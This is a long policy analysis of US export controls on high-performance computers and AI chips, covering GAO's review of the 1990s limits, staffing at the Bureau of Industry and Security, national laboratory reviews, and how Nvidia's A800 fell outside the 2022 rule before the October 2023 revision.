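Clinton announced looser controls in October 1995, and they took effect the following January. The new limits of 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS match figures in the study, but the limit of 2,000 for military buyers in China, Russia and similar countries is well below the level the study called uncontrollable. Officials told GAO that they had picked the lower limit to be cautious, but they had no documents or minutes showing how they chose it.

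Commerce issued 395 licences for these computers in fiscal year 1995 and 42 in 1997. Exporters now had to judge whether a buyer in China was civilian or military, and some officials and companies thought exporters lacked the information to do so. China bought 77 of the computers between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Seventeen computers ended up illegally in a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress then required companies to notify Commerce before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries in this group, and Senator Thad Cochran asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 decision.

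GAO reported in September 1998 that the study had no empirical evidence for its claim that the computers were uncontrollable. The study asserted that the cost of controlling them was no longer tolerable, but did not estimate that cost. Its criteria were also vague. It suggested that a model might become hard to track once its maker had sold 200 units, or perhaps several thousand.

The study also covered only American military uses, although Commerce and Defense had asked for an assessment of what particular countries could do with the computers. Goodman explained that the government did not systematically collect the data needed for that assessment. The study recommended that someone fill this gap, but the administration raised the limits without waiting.

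Some of the missing knowledge was available inside the government, but Commerce did not obtain it. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how such computers could help other countries design nuclear weapons. Energy did not complete a formal study until June 1998. The study concluded that the computers could help China's nuclear programme most, especially under a ban on nuclear tests. It also found that India and Pakistan, which had just tested weapons, might now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers in both countries had been able to get such machines without a licence for more than two years.

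GAO also asked American computer companies and their foreign subsidiaries who their foreign competitors were, and they named few. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to China, Russia or the other countries in that group. GAO concluded that those countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

### Commerce's reply

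William Reinsch, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, answered GAO at a hearing the day the report came out. The transcript is in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Reinsch argued that GAO had asked the wrong question. He said China needed only perhaps ten machines, not an industry that could compete with IBM, and might build them at great expense or buy them second-hand. He had brought an IBM chip smaller than a fingernail that would exceed 2,000 MTOPS by itself when it went on sale.

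For evidence, Reinsch pointed Cochran to the market, which had developed much as the study predicted. He added that the authors had much more data than they had published, but that companies had given it to them in confidence.

Reinsch acknowledged that officials had first asked which computers they could control and then looked at the risks. He thought this was the right order. He said someone could design a nuclear weapon on an ordinary PC, so selling PCs did harm national security, but nobody could stop the trade in them. He also argued that the armed forces depended on a healthy American computer industry, which made about half its revenue abroad.

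The critics' suspicion that Commerce had simply done what the companies wanted is hard to prove. Reinsch said the President had adopted the Defense Department's recommendation. When Cochran asked whether industry pressure explained the 2,000 limit, GAO's Harold Johnson said strong pressure would probably have produced a higher limit.

Reinsch was right about the pace of change, but his market evidence is weaker than it looks. GAO put the best confirmed Chinese computers at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and reported an official's view that Russia had never built one faster than 2,000. The study's lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 must therefore have come mainly from computers that American companies were already selling widely. If a computer becomes uncontrollable after two years of open sales, every relaxation of the rules helps justify the next. The 1998 market could not show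 what tighter controls would have achieved, because the government had loosened controls in 1996. The confidential data might have helped, but the senators could not check it, and it came from companies with a stake in the answer.

In April 1998, Goodman and Wolcott published a follow-up with Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*. The U.S. Departments of Commerce and Defense jointly announced its release. The report found that controls could still work but were much weaker than before. The three researchers had trouble finding applications that were extremely important, likely to interest a country of concern, and seriously hindered by the lack of a computer that governments could still control.

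They also proposed that the government review each computer at the highest speed to which its owner could upgrade it. Officials had been using its speed when it left the factory. GAO pointed out that the change would make some of the computers controllable again. Computer makers would also have needed more licences, which suggests that the researchers were not just passing on what companies told them.

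The government raised the limits again in July 1999, still without a clear definition of "uncontrollable". By 2002 the limit was 190,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers* (2006).

### Clusters and the end of the old measure

By then the measure was becoming less reliable, because a buyer could link many ordinary computers through a network, divide a problem among them, and get some of the power of a supercomputer. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted such a cluster as a high-performance computer. For export purposes, though, BIS did not add up the scores of machines on a standard network, so a cluster of a thousand computers was rated no higher than its fastest machine.

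Adding the scores of the computers in a cluster would have overstated its performance, because the computers spend time waiting for data from one another and the slowest part can hold up the rest. In 1995 Goodman and colleagues gave clusters only minimal attention and recommended a separate study. At the 1998 hearing Jeffrey Phillips of GAO reported that experts disagreed about how mature the technology was, although most expected further work to solve the problems.

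CTP had also become misleading for single machines. A vector processor, the type in a traditional Cray, applies one instruction to a long row of numbers and usually gets closer to its theoretical top speed than an ordinary processor does. CTP measured only theoretical speed, so it made machines with many cheap processors look too powerful compared with vector supercomputers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). Some calculations also required trade secrets about a computer's design, and even then experts could disagree about the result.

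In 2005 the United States and Japan proposed a simpler measure, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), and the Wassenaar countries accepted it unanimously. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) brought it into force in the United States on 24 April 2006.

### Working out a computer's score

The formula adds up the weighted speeds of all the processors in a computer:

APP = (W₁ × R₁) + (W₂ × R₂) + … + (Wₙ × Rₙ)

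In 2006, the limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. This measure is based on how many trillion additions and multiplications each processor can do per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. That number is multiplied by 0.9 for a vector processor and by 0.3 for any other kind, and the results for all the processors are added together.

The guide uses the Cray XT3 as an example. This machine joined hundreds or thousands of ordinary AMD Opteron processors through a special network. Each processor ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and did two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops. A machine with 1,024 of these processors scored about 1.6 weighted teraflops, more than twice the limit of 0.75, while one with 480 would have fallen just below the limit.

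A buyer could instead put 1,024 Opteron processors of the same speed into 256 servers, four in each, and link the servers by Ethernet, the ordinary office network. The rule counted only one server, so the whole cluster scored 4 × 0.00156, or about 0.006. The Cray and the cluster had the same peak speed, but the Cray's official score was 256 times higher. The Cray would do much better on problems whose parts constantly exchange data, but the cluster might be nearly as good on problems that split into independent parts.

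APP therefore left clusters of standard parts uncontrolled and concentrated on specially built machines. This was reasonable if nobody could trace ordinary servers anyway. But the exemption was broad, because the guide also treated InfiniBand and Myrinet, which were faster than ordinary Ethernet, as industry standards that did not trigger the adding-up rule. The exemption suited any company that sold servers in large numbers.

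According to the guide's acknowledgement, ISTAC, the industry and government committee on computers and electronics, developed the formula, supported its adoption at Wassenaar and wrote the first drafts of the guide. Its members included people from companies whose products the formula would rate, such as Intel and IBM. The acknowledgement mentions no company coalition, so the documents do not show whether industry lobbying groups also helped to shape the formula.

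The committee gave officials a useful measure, APP, which they could usually calculate from a manufacturer's published specifications without asking for trade secrets or running tests. Companies therefore lost some of their information advantage on this point. The judgement behind the formula is harder to check, because the guide contains little about the 0.9 weight beyond the statement that it reflects the share of peak speed observed "on applications of interest".

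Goodman and colleagues explained their assumptions at much greater length, which is partly why GAO could find so much wrong with them. Congress could argue about the two-year rule or the missing threat assessment because readers could see both the rule and the omission in the study. The government still depended on the companies even when it paid outsiders, since some of the best evidence on sales and competition was confidential company information. The results also went out of date, and the 2002 limit was about forty times the study's lower bound for 1995. Goodman and colleagues had asked for a fresh analysis at least every twelve months, but their own follow-up appeared almost two and a half years after the first study.

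## The agency's own engineers and other government experts, 2013 to 2024

BIS depended on companies and outside researchers partly because it employed too few people who could judge the hardware themselves. In June 2025, after reviewing eleven years of budget requests along with staffing and workload data, GAO reported that BIS had roughly twice as much money as in 2013 but almost exactly the same number of posts in Export Administration, its licensing division.

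### More money, same licensing division

BIS's yearly appropriation grew by about $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, or 104 percent (52 percent after inflation). About $58 million of that came in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS used the recent money mainly to tighten controls on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine and to set up an office that protects American information and communications systems from foreign adversaries. The new office has little to do with exports. In January 2025, for example, BIS banned the import and sale of certain internet-connected cars with Chinese or Russian parts. Of the 182 positions that BIS added over the period, 104 went to this office and most of the others went to investigators and analysts in Export Enforcement.

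The table compares positions in fiscal 2013 and 2024 with workload in 2013 and 2023.

| | 2013 | 2023 or 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All BIS positions | 403 | 585 | +45% |
| Export Enforcement positions | 171 | 247 | +44% |
| Export Administration positions | 217 | 218 | +0.5% |
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Rulings on whether a sale needs a licence | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
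| Foreign parties added to the Entity List, which restricts sales to them | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Product classification requests processed | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which department controls a product | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |

Dividing applications by Export Administration positions gives a rough measure of the load:

2013: 24,782 ÷ 217 ≈ 114 applications per position

2023: 37,943 ÷ 218 ≈ 174 applications per position

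If everyone in the division had only processed applications, each person would have had a little over two working days per application in 2013 and about a day and a half in 2023. The 2023 figure is slightly off because it divides 2023 applications by 2024 positions.

The ratio also omits several factors. Many people in the division write regulations or negotiate with allied governments, and reviewers in other departments do part of the work on applications. An application to ship a chipmaking machine may take weeks, compared with an hour for dental equipment. Staff also gained some time because classification and jurisdiction requests, which require technical work, became less common. The ratio counts positions, including vacant ones, and fourteen of the 218 were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. BIS had also moved thirty temporary staff, hired with emergency money for Ukraine, into permanent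 Export Administration jobs that had been empty. The number of people at work may therefore have risen while the number of positions stayed the same.

BIS was not especially slow despite its workload. According to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, it took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023 and approved 85 percent. But the average time is weak evidence of how closely anyone examined the hardware, because an overworked office can meet its deadlines by asking fewer questions.

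### The missing count of engineers

Under federal guidance, agencies should plan their workforce two or three years ahead. BIS last did this for the whole bureau in 2016, when it estimated how long its tasks took and recommended how it should grow from fiscal 2018 to 2022. It stopped mentioning the plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. Officials could not confirm to GAO whether BIS had used the plan after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left. They said that unpredictable budgets discouraged them from forecasting more than a year ahead. Their reluctance is understandable, but without a forecast Congress cannot tell how much expertise BIS would lose with a smaller budget.

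In a new assessment in March 2024, BIS found that it needed more enforcement staff and more technical experts. It told GAO that it had used a staffing model to work out how many, but it did not provide the model, and GAO could not see clearly how BIS had reached its figures. GAO left the figures out of its report because BIS called them highly preliminary, so the official estimate of the shortage is not public.

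The audit also contains no count of the engineers BIS already had, and that number cannot be inferred from the 218 positions. Export Administration handles everything on the Commerce Control List, from microorganisms to spacecraft, and since 2020 it has also handled many firearms. It could have hired ten chip engineers and lost ten specialists in other fields without changing the total.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (2024) correction to its chip rules names one official for technical questions about electronics and another for both computers and telecommunications. This is limited evidence, since other people presumably worked on the rules too, but it suggests that a company with a hard question about a chip would have had few people to call.

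GAO does not compare the engineers' pay with industry's either. Matt Borman, who left BIS in early 2025 after more than two decades, has said the bureau struggles to hire and keep people partly because they can earn more in industry. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official*, BIS attracts recruits with its mission and the chance to take on more responsibility sooner. This probably appeals more to a young engineer than to someone who has spent fifteen years designing processors, but BIS needs people with that experience to judge how easily a company could redesign a chip.

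### Whether more money would have helped

Former officials disagreed about the remedy at a House hearing in May 2023. Kevin Wolf, an export-control lawyer and former senior BIS official, said the bureau needed at least double its budget, along with more staff and expertise. He also wanted an office to measure whether controls work, because he said many decisions relied on "gut and anecdote and partial data". Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer and former Navy intelligence officer, asked for more resources for classifying products and developing the control list, the work that most needs engineers. Export Compliance Daily reported their testimony in *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears*.

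Nazak Nikakhtar, the former acting head of BIS, and Steve Coonen, a former Pentagon official, thought the agency's approach to licensing was a bigger problem than money. Nikakhtar called for "a complete culture shift on the licensing side". Coonen said that BIS approved sales of technologies with many military uses unless it had specific signs that the buyer would divert them, and that such signs were extremely hard to find.

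The two diagnoses are compatible. If managers approve a sale whenever they lack proof of diversion, an engineer who explains how an army could use the product will not change the decision. But a stricter bureau without engineers would refuse some harmless sales and write limits that companies could easily design around. According to Wolf's evidence, officials once found it easier to tell commercial uses of a technology from military ones, which is one reason the need for expertise had grown.

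Engineers also need data. Borman said that BIS only began to get a good picture of what actually left the country under its licences in the mid-2000s. Approvals alone don't show this, since exporters use only about half of the licences that BIS approves. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the bureau's core computer systems dated from 2006 and had received only patchwork fixes. The staff were mainly interested in enforcement, but a licensing engineer who wants to know how many similar machines a buyer already owns has to search the same sort of records.

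### The 2024 reorganisation

In BIS's older structure, the duties of the office responsible for national-security controls included policy, licences, classifications and advisory opinions, according to the bureau's *Export Administration* page. A separate Office of Technology Evaluation analysed trade data. Staff in the first office could use what they learned from applications when they worked on policy, but they had no deadlines for studying technologies that nobody had yet asked to export, as they did for applications.

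BIS set out to separate the two jobs in 2024. Eileen Albanese, who directed the national-security office, described the plan at a conference, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reorganizing Offices, Hiring New Senior Officials*. One new deputy assistant secretary would run the licensing offices. Another would be responsible for emerging technologies, the Office of Technology Evaluation, and the divisions for data analysis, investment security and the defence industry. A new international office would coordinate controls with allies.

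The change gave technology evaluation a senior official who did not also have to process applications. It may also have moved the evaluators further from the licensing officers, who see what companies are trying to sell. Albanese announced three new senior posts, but the division as a whole still had only 218 positions that year, so the reorganisation mostly rearranged BIS's existing expertise.

### The Pentagon's reviewers

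Commerce worked with six other agencies to develop and enforce the chip rules of 2022 and 2023, according to an earlier GAO report. BIS also runs a steering committee on emerging technologies, which helps develop possible control parameters. Its core members include the Departments of Defense, Energy and State.

The Defense Technology Security Administration probably has the largest group of technical reviewers outside BIS. Its export-control directorate combines formerly separate licensing and technology directorates, so engineers and licensing analysts now work in the same teams. They coordinate the Pentagon's comments on draft rules and its reviews of licence applications, and they represent the Pentagon when departments disagree about a licence. They therefore have a say in both where the rules set a limit and how officials apply it.

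DTSA is also busy. It processed 44,676 licences in 2019, including those for weapons exports under the State Department's rules as well as dual-use goods. Its semiconductor division has senior engineers but, according to DTSA, also handles cybersecurity, artificial intelligence, quantum computing, warships, artillery, land mines, robots, machine tools, and chemical, biological and nuclear technology. Knowledge of naval guns does not particularly help an engineer assess memory bandwidth, and DTSA's description of the division does not show how many of its staff specialise in chips.

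### How a national laboratory gets a case

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, does the Energy Department's share of the work. It reviewed 5,310 licence applications in fiscal 2019, according to its *FY 2019 Impact Report* (2020), and expected to review about 6,000 the following year. It also carried out 2,007 technical reviews for officials trying to stop suspicious shipments.

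*The Department of Energy's Export Licensing Process for Dual-Use and Munitions Commodities* (1999), by the department's Office of Inspector General, is old but gives the fullest account of how a case reaches a laboratory. Commerce sent the application electronically to Los Alamos, where staff loaded it onto a classified network. An analyst at Energy's headquarters usually assigned it to one of seven laboratories and other sites for the main technical analysis. Any of the others could add comments, and most cases also went to Lawrence Livermore for a check on the buyer. The headquarters analyst read the results and drafted a recommendation, which Energy sent to Commerce after a supervisor approved it. Energy missed the thirty-day deadline in only two of the sixty cases the inspectors reviewed.

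One weakness was that Commerce received Energy's recommendation and any conditions, but not the comments of the laboratories or the headquarters analysts. A BIS engineer would learn that Energy opposed a sale without seeing the laboratory's reasoning. The Department of Energy's inspector general had already warned in 1993 that the department might not be making full use of the laboratories' skills in export cases.

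The process had changed somewhat by 2024. Savannah River National Laboratory was one of three laboratories that helped with a surge of applications to send medical goods to Russia. Lauren Jackson, a former Defense Department licensing officer, did technical reviews of 162 of them. For each, Jackson considered the number of items, whether they had links to weapons programmes, armed forces or terrorists, and whether the buyer could reasonably need them. Jackson later received authority to give the first of the two sign-offs, which proposes the Energy Department's position on the application. Only federal employees at headquarters can give the second.

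The Energy Department pays for these reviews itself, through NNSA's budget for nuclear export controls. That budget was $44.2 million in fiscal 2024, but it also covers other work, such as helping other countries control sensitive exports.

### What the laboratories can test

Most of this is desk work, in which a specialist reads an application and compares it with other records. The laboratories also identify goods for investigators. NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024) reports more than 120 requests from enforcement agencies for technical analysis of what an item was and whether it could help a weapons programme.

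In principle the laboratories could do much more for chip controls. They run some of the world's fastest computers, so their scientists can measure how a processor performs on real weapons calculations rather than rely on its theoretical speed. Chip controls are also closely related to their usual work, since GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* lists modelling nuclear explosions as one military use of AI that needs advanced chips. Energy's belated 1998 study of exported computers shows that the department can assess a class of hardware.

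None of these NNSA documents describes a laboratory test of a particular chip for BIS. In the Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), NNSA asked for more money to equip and staff the laboratories to support controls on semiconductors and chipmaking machines, and to test emerging technologies. The request suggests that NNSA did not think the laboratories were already well equipped for this work.

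In September 2023 a teardown for Bloomberg News found that the processor in Huawei's new Mate 60 Pro was only a few years behind the leading chips, even though its maker, SMIC, was under American restrictions. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, then said that the government wanted to know the processor's precise composition, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Seeks Details on Made-in-China Huawei Chip as Debate Grows* (2023). TechCentral reported that a Commerce spokesman said much the same. Officials may have known more from secret sources than they could admit, but the first detailed public evidence came from people who bought the phone and took it apart, which a national laboratory could also have done.

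### Whether the laboratories are disinterested

The laboratories do not sell chips, so they are more independent than a chipmaker on where a limit should lie. But they are large customers of the companies whose products they would judge. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer, for example, runs on AMD processors. A laboratory that expects to buy its next machine from AMD wants the company to have enough revenue to develop it, and some of that revenue may come from China. Its scientists may also rely on the company for early information about new chips, and may not want to annoy the people who provide it.

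Some laboratories also have corporate managers. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia for the government, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Export Control Reform and Impacts to Nonproliferation* (2019). Honeywell is a big exporter of different controlled goods from Nvidia's and has its own interest in how strict the rules are, although the two companies are not rivals.

These interests are real but fairly weak. A chipmaker's employee may see a limit make the company's product unsellable, while a laboratory scientist would at most face a slower or more expensive computer some years later. The laboratories also have a bias toward strict limits, because their mission is nuclear security and they lose nothing when an exporter loses a sale. Federal staff must also approve the final recommendation. The laboratories' ties to suppliers would matter most if BIS asked one of them to recommend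 a numerical limit for chips, since the scientists who know the hardware best may work most closely with its makers. Officials would then need to know at least which contracts the laboratory had with the affected companies.

### Advice that BIS did not pass on or keep

GAO also found that BIS made poor use of some of the help it had. BIS did not show other departments the whole file on an application, partly for technical reasons. It processes applications in its own unclassified system, while the other departments use the Pentagon's classified one. BIS sends applications to that system, but not its reports on foreign buyers. BIS accepted that no single system held everything the reviewers needed. It said its own system could be changed to pass on more documents, but that the Pentagon was responsible for adding new functions to the classified system. In its 2025 budget request, BIS asked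 for $3.5 million to begin modernising its computers.

The more serious complaint was about licence conditions, which let reviewers accept a sale while restricting, for example, who may use a machine or what they may make with it. Defense officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences after the departments had agreed on those conditions in the Operating Committee. The buyers were in countries including China, India, Singapore and Ukraine. Nobody had told the Pentagon, whose reviewers found out when they looked up the old licences as precedents for new applications.

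BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven licences. It said the conditions on three of them only repeated promises the exporter had already made, and those on the other two concerned goods or uses that were not part of the sale. To justify the removals, it cited a memorandum it had sent to the other departments in 2014 to keep redundant conditions off licences. BIS said it had in fact imposed conditions on the last two of the seven.

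If BIS described the five cases correctly, the removals may have done no harm. Seven licences are also few compared with the tens of thousands of applications BIS handles each year, and because Defense selected them, they are not evidence of how common the practice was. But a Pentagon engineer may have had a reason for a condition that looked redundant to a BIS licensing officer, and the officer could have asked. Defense officials told GAO that the leaders of both agencies agreed the memorandum did not allow BIS to remove conditions on its own.

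BIS said it had agreed in 2023 to stop making such removals and to send disputed conditions to the departments for discussion. GAO doubted that this would be enough, since the seven licences had already been through that process when BIS changed them. It recommended that BIS consult the other departments before changing their conditions, agree on new written guidance with them, give them access to all relevant information, and write a long-term workforce plan. Commerce accepted all four recommendations. In December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists all four as open.

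## The 2022 and 2023 chip rules and what chipmakers knew

On 7 October 2022 BIS released its first general limits on sales of AI chips to China. About a month later, Chinese server makers were offering a new Nvidia chip that did nearly the same job as a restricted one but fell outside the limits. BIS did not change the limits until October 2023. The case is a good test of the information advantage because BIS published the 2022 and 2023 limits, along with its replies to the industry's comments, and Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications.

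### A test with two conditions

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions at once. The first concerned computing performance. The exporter took the number of operations the chip could carry out each second, in trillions, and multiplied it by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A result of 4,800 or more met the condition. BIS gave two examples of chips exactly at the limit:

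600 trillion operations a second × 8 bits = 4,800

300 trillion operations a second × 16 bits = 4,800

The multiplication puts chips that work with short and long numbers on the same scale.

The second condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with chips other than its working memory. BIS probably added this to target the training of the largest AI models, which developers run on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. The condition also exempts fast chips that are mostly used on their own, such as those in gaming computers.

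BIS would normally refuse a licence for a chip that met both conditions. The rule used the highest figures the manufacturer claimed, so exporters could apply the test from a product brochure. This made the rule easy to administer, but it also let any chip designer work out which side of the limit a planned product would fall on.

### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia's A100 was then one of the main chips for training AI models. Nvidia's specifications list its speed as 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. (Nvidia also advertises double that speed for calculations in which half the numbers are zero, but the rule excluded such figures.) Its data rate was 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 therefore exceeded the first limit by 4 percent and met the second exactly, which suggests that officials set the limits with this chip in mind.

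Nvidia made the A800 for Chinese customers, with a data rate of 400 gigabytes a second, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*. Its other main specifications were the same or nearly the same as the A100's, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*.

| | 2022 limit | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|---|
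| Operations (trillions a second) × bits | 4,800 or more | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Data rate (gigabytes a second) | 600 or more | 600 | 400 |
| Meets both conditions? | | Yes | No |

The A800's computing score was still above 4,800, but the rule did not cover the chip because its data rate fell below the other threshold. A rate of 599 gigabytes per second would have been low enough. HotHardware wondered whether Nvidia had left itself room to sell a version with 500 gigabytes per second the following year.

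In a statement to Reuters carried by Euronews (2022), Nvidia said the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control and cannot be programmed to exceed it". Nvidia mentioned programming because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted data rate. The rule's drafters had evidently considered that a company might slow a chip with software that the buyer could undo, but the rule did not cover chips that were slowed permanently.

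Wayne Lam, an analyst at CCS Insight, called the A800's slower connection a significant downgrade for data centres that rely on thousands of chips, according to ETCentric's *Nvidia Offers Advanced Chip to Clear U.S. Export Control List*. The size of the slowdown depends on how long the chips spend moving data. If a training step takes 100 milliseconds on A100s, with 90 for computing and 10 for transfers over the affected connections, the transfers would take 15 milliseconds on A800s and the whole step 105, or 5 percent longer. If transfers took 40 of the original 100 milliseconds, the step would take 120 on A800s. Skilled programmers can often reduce the slowdown by having the chips compute while they wait for data. In 2023 BIS said it had learned that some chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

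Nvidia also moved quickly. It said the A800 had gone into production "in Q3", so production began no later than about three weeks after BIS released the rule. That assumes Nvidia meant its own third quarter, which ended on about 31 October. If it meant the calendar quarter, production began at least a week before the release.

In late August 2022 the US government privately told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China and Russia. According to Nvidia's stock-market filing, the order also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate. Nvidia therefore knew the form of the test about six weeks before BIS published it, and with about $400 million of Chinese sales in one quarter at stake, it had reason to study it. Fortune (2023) reported that Nvidia later altered the H100 for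 China too.

### The repair of October 2023

BIS dropped the data-rate condition and kept the threshold of 4,800, applied to a measure it now called total processing performance. The measure is still speed multiplied by bit length, but BIS defined "operation" more carefully. Each multiply-and-add step, the basic calculation in a neural network, counts as two operations.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The table gives the limits for chips designed or marketed for data centres.

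| Total processing performance | Performance density | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which may object |

The A800 has the same area as the A100, about 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04. The chip exceeds the limit in the first row and both limits in the second. BIS did not need the density measure to restrict it, because removing the data-rate condition was enough.

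BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If a company cut the A100's design in half, each half would measure 413 square millimetres and score 2,496, well below 4,800. Under a limit on score alone, a buyer could order two. But each half would still have a density of 6.04, so it would need a licence. A quarter of an A100 would score only 1,248 and fall outside the rule. BIS presumably accepted this because a buyer would need four times as many chips and would have to connect them all.

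The new limits left a different gap, because a company can lower a chip's density by making the chip large relative to its computing power. A chip that scores just under 2,400 and is larger than about 750 square millimetres has a density below 3.2, which puts it outside every row of the table. Nvidia later used this gap for the H20.

Dropping the data-rate condition also had a drawback, because it brought some fast gaming chips under control. BIS exempted chips that were not "designed or marketed" for data centres if they scored below 4,800, and let sellers of higher-scoring ones use the notice procedure. The exemption depends partly on how a company chooses to describe its product, and BIS asked the public how to define such chips more precisely.

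### Whom BIS consulted

The fullest public account of how BIS wrote the rules comes from GAO, which interviewed the officials in 2024. The officials began work on the first rule in spring 2022, drawing on public comments from 2018 about emerging technologies and on information that the National Security Council had sent in January. Energy Department officials who knew about advanced chips gave technical help. BIS consulted ISTAC about how to avoid disrupting the market, and asked experts in federal agencies and companies how to set the technical limits. Six departments besides Commerce then reviewed the drafts.

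So companies helped with the first rule, though some later complained that BIS had not consulted them adequately. Neither GAO nor BIS has said which companies took part, what officials showed them, or who proposed the 600 figure. Researchers outside government had published work on chip controls before the rule, but GAO's account does not mention them as a source.

BIS must have had a lot of specialised help with the part of the 2022 rule on chipmaking machines. One entry covers machines that fill tiny holes with cobalt or tungsten and leave gaps no wider than three nanometres. Another covers a process that lays down tungsten at between 100 and 500 degrees Celsius and then treats it with a hydrogen plasma. A general electronics engineer could hardly have written these entries. They probably came from people who had worked with such machines at a toolmaker, chip factory or laboratory, though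 the published record doesn't identify them.

ISTAC's part in the second rule is clearer. BIS wrote that it had "engaged extensively" with its committees to revise the chip limits and had worked closely with ISTAC on the new calculation method. BIS and ISTAC considered publishing a practitioner's guide, as they had for the supercomputer formula in 2006, but decided to simplify the rule instead. BIS also drew on press reports, public comments and intelligence. Some ISTAC members worked for chip companies, and the rule they helped with restricted exports of Nvidia's A800.

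### Whether anyone warned BIS

No public document shows that anyone told BIS before October 2022 that a company could escape the rule by slowing a chip's connections, and GAO reports no such warning. But ISTAC's closed sessions and companies' private briefings leave no public record, so a warning could easily have gone unreported. Nvidia declined to tell Reuters whether it had consulted the Commerce Department about the A800, and the department also declined to comment, according to Euronews.

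The written comments do not settle the matter either, because BIS asked for them only after it had issued the rule. It received 43 comments and grouped them into 78 topics. One commenter warned that Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting computing power in other countries, and another that the owner of a permitted computer could quietly upgrade it into a supercomputer. But none of the 78 topics concerns a chip with a reduced data rate. By the time the comment period closed, though, the A800 was in the news, so companies that sold such chips had no reason to mention them, and other commenters could assume that BIS already knew about them.

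Any careful reader could see the gap without a company's help, because a chip that failed either condition was not controlled. But BIS would have had to ask Nvidia's engineers and sales staff what a slower chip would cost, how soon it could be ready, and whether Chinese customers would still want it.

The chipmaker employees who knew about design plans may not have been the people BIS was talking to. Mary Thornton of the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chipmakers, told a BIS committee in late 2023 that its committees included many "compliance-oriented folks" who might not know their companies' longer-term plans. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Control Uncertainty Is at 'All Time High,' Chip Industry Official Says* reported the remark. If Thornton was right, an ISTAC member from a chipmaker could have answered every question honestly without knowing what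 the design teams were doing. But if product planners replaced compliance staff, the people who decide which chips to build would hear BIS discuss its next limits.

### How companies supply facts outside the committees

Companies can also reach BIS through Congress, meetings with senior officials and public statements. In a comment on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's complaint that the rule was too broad and that Chinese products would replace American ones. In July 2023 the chief executives of Intel, Qualcomm and Nvidia went to Washington to meet senior officials, and SIA publicly urged the administration to hold off on further restrictions until it had consulted the industry more fully.

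Officials also learn from the questions companies ask. Thea Kendler, who then ran Export Administration, gave a public briefing on 13 October 2022, the day the 2022 rule was formally published. Companies and others had already sent in more than 100 questions, according to Kendler (2022). When a company asks whether a rule covers an unusual product, officials learn that the product exists, which they might not have known when they wrote the rule.

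Licence applications contain more reliable information because false statements in them carry penalties. The 2023 rule extended this to some chips just below the main limits by requiring companies to notify BIS before shipping them to China and wait up to 25 days while BIS and other departments consider the risk. Officials can therefore object before such a chip is shipped. If a similar procedure had covered chips just below the limits in 2022, Nvidia would have had to tell BIS about the A800 before selling it.

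BIS expected about 3,000 of these notices a year. According to GAO, officials had received 66 by late 2024, about a year after the procedure began. Companies may have kept their products out of the notice range, or doubted that BIS would let the sales go ahead. BIS's forecast was about 45 times the actual number, and sellers could probably have given it a more accurate one.

### What the industry asked for and what it got

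BIS does not name the commenters in its summary, so readers can't match the requests to Nvidia or any other company. The summary does show which kinds of request succeeded.

| Request in the comments on the 2022 rule | BIS's decision in October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Explain how to calculate a chip's performance | Accepted |
| Replace a vague catch-all with a list of the affected control-list entries | Accepted; BIS listed nine |
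| Stop controlling know-how for using a computer more strictly than know-how for using the chip inside it | Accepted |
| Exempt computers that contain only one restricted chip, unless the aim is evasion | Refused |
| Narrow the controls on goods that foreign companies make with American technology | Refused |
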